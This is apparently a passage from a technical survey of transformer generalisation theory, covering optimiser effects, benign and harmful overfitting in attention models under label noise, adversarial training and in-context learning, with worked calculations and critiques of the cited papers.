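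In those experiments, gradient descent moved attention towards the signal token and left only a small gap between training and test loss. Adam behaved much like sign gradient descent, except that the final reversal in the queries did not occur. When Adam averaged squared gradients over long periods, as it usually does in practice, its training loss fell at a sublinear rate, so the theorem's linear rate does not apply to Adam with its usual settings.

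Li and colleagues also tried inputs with five signal and five noise tokens. Under sign gradient descent and Adam, attention for each training example settled on a single noise token. Under gradient descent, the loss fell quickly while the attention weights stayed near the uniform value of 0.1. The value weights fitted the training data. Gradient descent was faster here, but its learning rate was 10,000 times larger. The finding that sign gradient descent trains faster comes from runs in which both used the same learning rate, which gives them very different step sizes.

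For a test on real images, Li and colleagues trained the model to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. They multiplied every pixel by a factor λ and added noise with standard deviation 1 − λ to a border seven pixels wide. All methods brought the training loss below 0.05 on 2,000 images. Gradient descent had a lower test loss than sign gradient descent at every noise level, and Adam was also sensitive to strong noise. The comparison favours gradient descent somewhat, because its learning rate was adjusted to the noise level and it trained for 500 passes instead of 200. Test loss also penalises confident mistakes, so the difference in accuracy may be smaller.

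Li and colleagues conclude that Adam needs cleaner data than gradient descent. That is plausible for tasks that both methods can fit, but they acknowledge that gradient descent often fails to train real transformers well, so the two can't be compared fairly there. Their theory also assumes that every step uses the full dataset, without weight decay. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) gives the corresponding equations for small batches with weight decay, but in a network without attention. Each update adds the decay term to the batch's gradient before taking the sign, so a weight stops growing once the decay term is larger than the gradient.

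The theorem is also evidence against the idea of "train faster, generalize better". Hardt and colleagues argued in 2016 that if training takes few steps, replacing one example can change the model only slightly, which keeps training and test loss close. Li and colleagues offer their result as a counterexample, and it does refute the idea as a general rule. It does not contradict bounds for stochastic gradient descent, where a tiny change in a gradient changes the step only slightly, whereas in sign gradient descent it can reverse a full step.

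### Checks that separate fitting from learning

The most direct check is to measure the loss on held-out data repeatedly, since a single early measurement would miss the late improvement in grokking. Accuracy should be measured too, because it can disagree with the loss, as it does in the model of Li and colleagues. The held-out data should also be chosen so that likely shortcuts fail. If the same background appears in the training and test images, for example, a model can do well on the test by attending to the background.

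Training a second copy of the model on shuffled labels shows how much of the fall in training loss requires no rule at all. If the loss falls as fast with shuffled labels as with the true ones, its speed is not evidence of learning. A faster fall with the true labels shows that the model can use some structure in them, although this may be a shortcut. Both copies need the same optimiser and learning rate, and the comparison should cover the whole loss curve, because a large model may reach zero loss in both cases.

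Measuring how much the model has changed can reveal lazy training. Kumar and colleagues use the relative change in the weights, ‖w − w₀‖/‖w₀‖. Chizat and colleagues measure the share of ReLU units that are active on the same inputs before and after training, where a value near 100 per cent indicates a nearly linear model. For attention, comparing the attention weights on the same held-out inputs is better, because in Frozen-QK the attention weights changed even though the query and key weights did not.

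Attention can change a lot during training without becoming more useful. In the model of Li and colleagues, it moves almost as far as it can in the wrong direction. If the informative token is known, researchers can measure how much attention it receives. Otherwise, they can replace the trained attention weights with those from the start of training and measure the held-out loss again. A rise in loss means the model's predictions depend on the trained attention weights, while no change means the other weights account for the performance.

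## When is fitting noisy labels harmless?

In benign overfitting, a model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new data almost as well as possible. If such a model predicts new data poorly, the overfitting is harmful. Bartlett and colleagues analysed benign overfitting for linear regression in 2020, and others have since found it in small neural networks.

Suppose a random 10 per cent of all labels are wrong. Even the best rule then has an error of 10 per cent on new labels. A model can fit a wrong training label with little increase in this error if it ties the label to a feature of that one example that won't occur in new data. An attention layer can do this by attending to the informative token in most examples and to an irrelevant token in the mislabelled ones.

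### Signal tokens, noise tokens and flipped labels

Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, proved that gradient descent can find such a solution in two steps. Their training set has n examples, each with T tokens in d dimensions. One token is the signal, which equals μ₁ if the true label is 1 and μ₂ if it is −1, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal vectors of length ρ. The other T − 1 tokens are Gaussian noise, orthogonal to both signals and of length about √d. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is therefore ρ/√d. Each label flips with probability η.

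The model has the same form as in Tarzanagh and colleagues' token-selection theory, with each token serving as its own key. The query vector p and the output vector v both start at zero and are trained with logistic loss. The prediction is the sign of the output.

### Two steps from zero

At the start, every token has weight 1/T and every output is 0. The gradient for p is zero, because with v = 0 it makes no difference which token the model attends to. The first step of size β therefore changes only v, which becomes

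v = (β/2Tn) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ₁ + … + xᵢ_T),

where the sum runs over the examples and yᵢ is the given label, right or wrong. Each signal occurs in about half of the examples, and its contributions add up except where a flipped label cancels a correct one. Each noise token occurs only once, and in high dimensions it is almost orthogonal to all the others.

As before, a token's value is its contribution to the output times the label. After the first step, the signal token has the value β(1 − 2η)ρ²/(4T) in a clean example and minus that in a flipped one. Every noise token has the value βd/(2Tn), so it supports its own example's label even when that label is wrong. The size of the signal's value divided by that of a noise token's is

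n · SNR² · (1 − 2η)/2.

If this ratio exceeds T − 1, the signal outweighs all the noise tokens combined. The model then classifies the clean examples correctly and misclassifies those with flipped labels.

In the second step, the logistic loss gives each example a weight of 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is its output times its label, so the misclassified examples get the largest weights. Their noise tokens gain the most value. Each of these examples pushes p towards its own noise tokens and away from the signal, while clean examples push p towards the signal. The two groups have opposite effects on the signal's attention score, but not on the scores of the noise tokens, which they don't share.

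Magen and colleagues ran these two steps with n = 200, d = 40,000, T = 2, ρ = 30, η = 0.05 and β = 0.025. The formulas give these approximate values if we ignore the small overlaps between noise tokens.

| | Clean example | Flipped example | New clean example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output times label after step 1 | 1.89 | −0.64 | 1.27 |
| Weight in step 2 | 0.13 | 0.66 | – |
| Attention to the signal after step 2 | 58% | 5% | 53% |
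| Output times label after step 2 | 2.43 | 2.60 | 1.60 |

A flipped example ends up with 95 per cent of its attention on its own noise token, whose value is large enough to produce the wrong label. A new example's noise token has a value close to zero, so the signal determines the prediction. In the actual run, the model likewise fit only the clean training examples after one step and all 200 after two, and it was still accurate on clean test data.

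After two steps, the outputs in the table classify every training point correctly, but their average logistic loss is still about 0.08.

### What the theorem requires

Theorem 5 of Magen and colleagues gives conditions under which two steps are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ. C is a large constant that depends on the number of tokens.

- The dimension d is at least C n² log(n/δ)/η².
- The signal has length c√(d/n) with c at least 6(T − 1), so the SNR is c/√n.
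- The flip rate η is at most 1/C.
- The step size lies within 2 per cent of a prescribed value, which is proportional to n/d and grows like 1/√η as η shrinks.
- There are at least C log(1/δ) examples.

The model then classifies all training points correctly, and its error on new data with flipped labels is at most

η + exp(−√n/2) + exp(−C₁ηd/(c^0.1 n^1.5)),

where C₁ is another constant. The last two terms vanish as n and d grow, which leaves the unavoidable error η. The theorem nominally allows η = 0, but the dimension and the step size would then have to be infinite.

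These conditions are much stricter than the experiment suggests are necessary. For n = 200 and η = 0.05, n²/η² is 16 million, compared with the 40,000 dimensions that Magen and colleagues used. The narrow range of step sizes is needed only to finish in two steps. With a step 250 times smaller, the model fitted the clean examples after one step and reached benign overfitting after about 150.

The theorem's guarantee about attention is also weaker than the experimental result. It guarantees that at least 1/(1 + (T − 1)c^2.1) of a clean example's attention is on the signal, and at most 1/(1 + (T − 1)c²) of a flipped example's. For two tokens and c = 6, these bounds are 2.3 and 2.7 per cent, so they don't establish that clean examples attend mainly to the signal. A remark in the paper raises the first bound to 1/T when c is held constant. The remark's proof treats the clean examples' weights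 in the second step as constants while η shrinks, but the growing step size makes these weights shrink exponentially.

With the prescribed step size, two tokens, c = 6 and η = 0.05, the same calculation gives signal attention of about 9 per cent in clean examples and 0.2 per cent in flipped ones. The first step is so large that it nearly eliminates the loss on clean examples, and the flipped examples then push p away from the signal. Predictions for new data remain correct because the signal value is large enough to outweigh the near-zero values of the noise tokens even when it receives little attention. Benign overfitting thus requires less attention to the signal in flipped examples than in clean ones, but the signal need not receive most of the attention in clean examples.

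### Two solutions with zero training error

Two steps of gradient descent don't show where longer training leads, so Magen and colleagues also studied the solution with the largest margin when the lengths of the vectors v and p are limited. The margin is the smallest value of output times label across the training examples. Such solutions roughly correspond to long training with weight decay.

A short calculation shows which solution wins. Suppose every training example must have an output times label of 1, and p can grow long enough to select any token. One option is to read a noise token in every example. This requires v = Σ yᵢξᵢ/d, where ξᵢ is the chosen noise token, and the squared length of v is about n/d. The other option is to read the signal in clean examples and a noise token in flipped ones, which requires a squared length of about 2/ρ² + ηn/d. The second is shorter, and so has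 the larger margin, if

SNR² > 2/((1 − η)n).

Dividing attention between signal and noise in the clean examples does no better than the better of these two options.

Both solutions have zero training error because they fit every training label, including the wrong ones, but the first is useless on new data and the second is nearly optimal. The strength of the signal and the number of examples that share it determine which solution has the larger margin.

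Magen and colleagues prove the corresponding theorems with unspecified constants. If the SNR is at least a large constant divided by √n, and d is at least of order n² log n, the largest-margin solution fits all labels and its test error approaches η as d grows. The same holds for the shortest v and p that achieve a given, sufficiently large margin. If the SNR is below a small constant divided by √n, the largest-margin solution still fits all labels but misclassifies at least one in sixteen new clean examples. They prove this last result only for two tokens.

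They also mapped the test accuracy of gradient descent for many combinations of n and SNR, with d = 900, five tokens and η = 0.1. They measured accuracy once the model had fitted all training labels and averaged it over five runs. The boundary between high and low accuracy followed the curve SNR² = 2.1/n, close to the 2.2/n that the calculation above gives for this flip rate. Gradient descent was not explicitly maximising the margin, so the close match between the constants may be partly luck. For n = 100, the boundary is at an SNR of about 0.145. A signal token only one-seventh as long as a noise token is then enough for high accuracy, because about 50 examples share each signal. With 400 examples, an SNR of about 0.07 is enough.

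Whether overfitting is benign depends on the dimension d as well as the SNR. With n = 500 examples and ρ fixed at 30, overfitting was benign at d = 1,000, harmful at somewhat lower dimensions, and absent at the lowest, where the model could not fit the flipped labels within 100,000 steps. Raising d lowers the SNR, but it also makes the noise tokens more nearly orthogonal, so memorising one example interferes less with the others. The theorems require d to be of order n², which is probably more than necessary, since d = 2n was enough here. Magen and colleagues also observed benign overfitting in a four-layer attention model, after about 20 steps, and in training with weight decay, after about 150 steps.

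### Does it count without wrong labels?

*Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a threshold of the same order in a model closer to a real transformer. The model has separate query, key and value matrices, all trained from a random start, and a fixed output layer. No label is flipped, and each input has one signal token and several noise tokens, like an image with one informative patch.

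If n·SNR² is large enough, the training loss falls below any chosen ε and the test loss is close to zero. If it is small enough, the training loss falls just as low, but the test loss stays above a positive constant. In both cases the number of steps is proportional to 1/ε, so the guaranteed rate is sublinear. Unlike Theorem 5 of Magen and colleagues, this result covers the training loss itself, not only the signs of the outputs. But for n = 20, ε = 0.01 and an SNR of 1, it requires about 4 million entries in the queries and keys and about 16 trillion in the tokens, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the experiments used 512 and 1,024.

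In those experiments, the boundary followed n·SNR² = 1,000, which looks almost 500 times stricter than the 2.1 in Magen and colleagues' experiments. Most of the gap comes from the definition of SNR. Jiang and colleagues make one noise token in each input 20 times longer than the others but leave it out when computing SNR. Measuring SNR against that token puts the boundary at n·SNR² = 1,000/400 = 2.5.

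The two groups disagree about what the result means. Magen and colleagues object that label noise is essential for studying whether a perfect fit conflicts with good predictions. When all labels are correct, a model that uses only the signal fits the training set and predicts new data perfectly, so the two goals don't conflict. When some labels are flipped, the model must predict against the signal on those examples to reach zero training error.

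The objection holds for the benign half of the result, where the model learns a consistent rule from data it could also have memorised. It is weaker for the harmful half, where the transformer memorises noise in the inputs even though a perfect rule is available. Jiang and colleagues therefore prove that harmful overfitting can occur without wrong labels. They do not prove benign overfitting under its usual definition, which requires the fitted labels to include noise.

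In *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) study this kind of model when some training labels are flipped and each input has two tokens. They divide training into three stages. In the first, the error is large. In the second, the model learns mainly the signal if n·SNR² is large and mainly the noise if it is small. In the third, the training loss falls below ε in both cases. When n·SNR² is large, the bound on the test error approaches the flip rate α. When it is small, the test loss stays above a constant, which rises from 0.483 for α = 0 to 0.721 for α = ½.

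The evidence for label noise is weaker than the theorems suggest. As printed, the data definition makes the signal token follow the observed label instead of the true one. The signal would then agree with every label, flipped or not, and the training set would contain no wrong labels to memorise. This may be a slip, because the proof separates the true label from the observed one. The harmful bound also says little when many labels are wrong. At α = 0.4 it is 0.674, while even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected loss of 0.673. (The paper also describes the work of Magen and colleagues as lacking label noise, which is incorrect.)

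### When only attention trains

The model of Magen and colleagues can fit a flipped example because v learns to give the example's noise tokens the wrong label. Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, ask whether attention can overfit benignly by itself. They fix the output vector so that it classifies the signal correctly, and train only the key–query matrix and the query vector, from random initialization. Each input has one strong signal token, some weak signal tokens and some pure noise tokens. One of the weak tokens points to the wrong class, so the model can fit a flipped label by attending to it.

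The threshold for SNR² is again of order 1/n, but it separates different outcomes. Well above it, at some point in training the model fits all the clean examples and none of the flipped ones, and predicts new data correctly. Well below it, the model can fit the flipped labels too and still predict well, provided that SNR² is at least of order d^(−1/4). Sakamoto and Sato argue, but do not prove, that overfitting is harmful only when SNR² falls below about 1/√d, because the chance overlaps between noise tokens are then larger than the squared length of the signal and attention can no longer find the signal reliably.

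Their experiments used 20 examples, eight tokens and a flip rate of 0.2.

| Dimension | Signal length | n·SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 100% | 87% | harmful |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 100% | 100% | benign |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 100% | flipped labels not fitted |

The benign run has n·SNR² = 4, but the theorem covers only values far below 1, so the boundary is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

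A fixed output vector works with weaker signals because it already gives the signal token the right value, whereas an output vector trained on weak signals learns mostly noise. But with a fixed output vector, attention takes much longer to learn the signal than to fit the training labels. The signal's attention score grows only like n·SNR² · log t, so the required time contains the factor exp(1/(n·SNR²)), which is about 150 when n·SNR² is 0.2 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1. Until attention learns the signal, the model can fit all its training labels but still predict poorly, as in grokking, so the overfitting would look harmful if training stopped then.

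Magen and colleagues criticised an earlier version of this work because its results depended on how attention behaved during training. The final version removes that condition. Sakamoto and Sato point out in turn that their own analysis goes beyond the first few steps.

They also retrained the last attention layer of pretrained image and language models with 10 per cent of the labels flipped. On a news-classification dataset, the training loss was zero at every sample size, but test accuracy fell from 83.6 per cent with 20 examples to 77.6 per cent with 1,000. On handwritten digits, the training loss was almost as low and accuracy rose from 88.5 to 91.4 per cent. The SNR of such data is unknown, so these results illustrate both kinds of overfitting but do not test the threshold. Runs with correct labels would show how much of the error comes from the flipped labels.

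### Attacks on the input and noise in the prompt

Adversarial training changes the inputs instead of the labels. At each step, an attacker moves every token by up to a distance τ to raise the loss as much as possible, and the model trains on the altered input. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the model of Jiang and colleagues, again without flipped labels.

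If τ is well below the length of the signal, attention trains much as usual, and the condition on n·SNR² stays the same. If τ is larger but still less than the signal's length, the perturbations cancel the updates that would separate signal from noise. Attention stays nearly uniform and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It can still reach a low loss under attack, but the condition on n·SNR² becomes stricter by a factor of 1/ε, or 100 for a target loss of 0.01. In both cases, the error on attacked test data is at most

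exp(−C d SNR² (1 − τ/ρ)²).

An attack half as long as the signal therefore reduces the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack. This paper also has no wrong labels, so Magen and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

Wrong labels can also occur in the prompt. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) studied this experimentally in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, following a theory by Frei and Vardi. Each prompt contains N labelled points from two Gaussian clusters with centres at μ and −μ, where μ has length R and changes from prompt to prompt. The model multiplies each point by its label, averages the results, and compares the average with a new point through one trained matrix. The model has no softmax, so the experiments test the balance between signal and noise but not token selection.

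A flipped label can influence the prediction for its own point, because that point is part of the average. If the trained matrix is a multiple of the identity, as the symmetry of the task suggests, a point's own contribution is about d/N. The other points contribute about (1 − 2ε)R² in favour of the true label, where ε is the flip rate. A new point is not in the average, so (1 − 2ε)R² only has to exceed random overlaps of about √(d/N) for the model to classify it correctly. The model therefore reproduces wrong labels in the prompt but classifies new points correctly when (1 − 2ε)R² lies between √(d/N) and d/N. In the paper's example of benign overfitting, d = 1,000, N = 20, R = 8.97 and ε = 0.2, so (1 − 2ε)R² is about 48, between 7 and 50. Because 48 is so close to the upper limit, the model would probably fail to reproduce some of the wrong labels.

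### The optimiser can move the boundary

The outcome also depends on how the model trains. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a two-layer convolutional network without attention, trained on correct labels with an SNR below about 1/√n. Ordinary gradient descent brings the training loss close to zero but misclassifies at least 24 per cent of new examples. If training instead flips a small random share of the labels afresh at every step, the training loss stays above a constant and the test error is close to zero. When a wrong label is permanent, the model can lower its loss by memorising that example. Temporary flips keep undoing what the model has memorised, while the signal continues to grow because many examples share it.

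Sign gradient descent can have the opposite effect. In the theorem of Li and colleagues, where attention moves to the noise, the signal has length 1 and the noise has a length of at least order n². The SNR is therefore at most of order 1/n², far below 1/√n. For 20 examples and constants of 1, that is 0.0025, compared with 0.32 at the boundary that Magen and colleagues measured. This puts the theorem's setting far on the harmful side, although the comparison is only approximate because the two models differ in their weights, noise and optimisers, and Li and colleagues flip no labels. In their main experiment, gradient descent moved attention towards the signal, unlike sign gradient descent. The SNR there was about 0.5, so n·SNR² was about 5, which is on the benign side.
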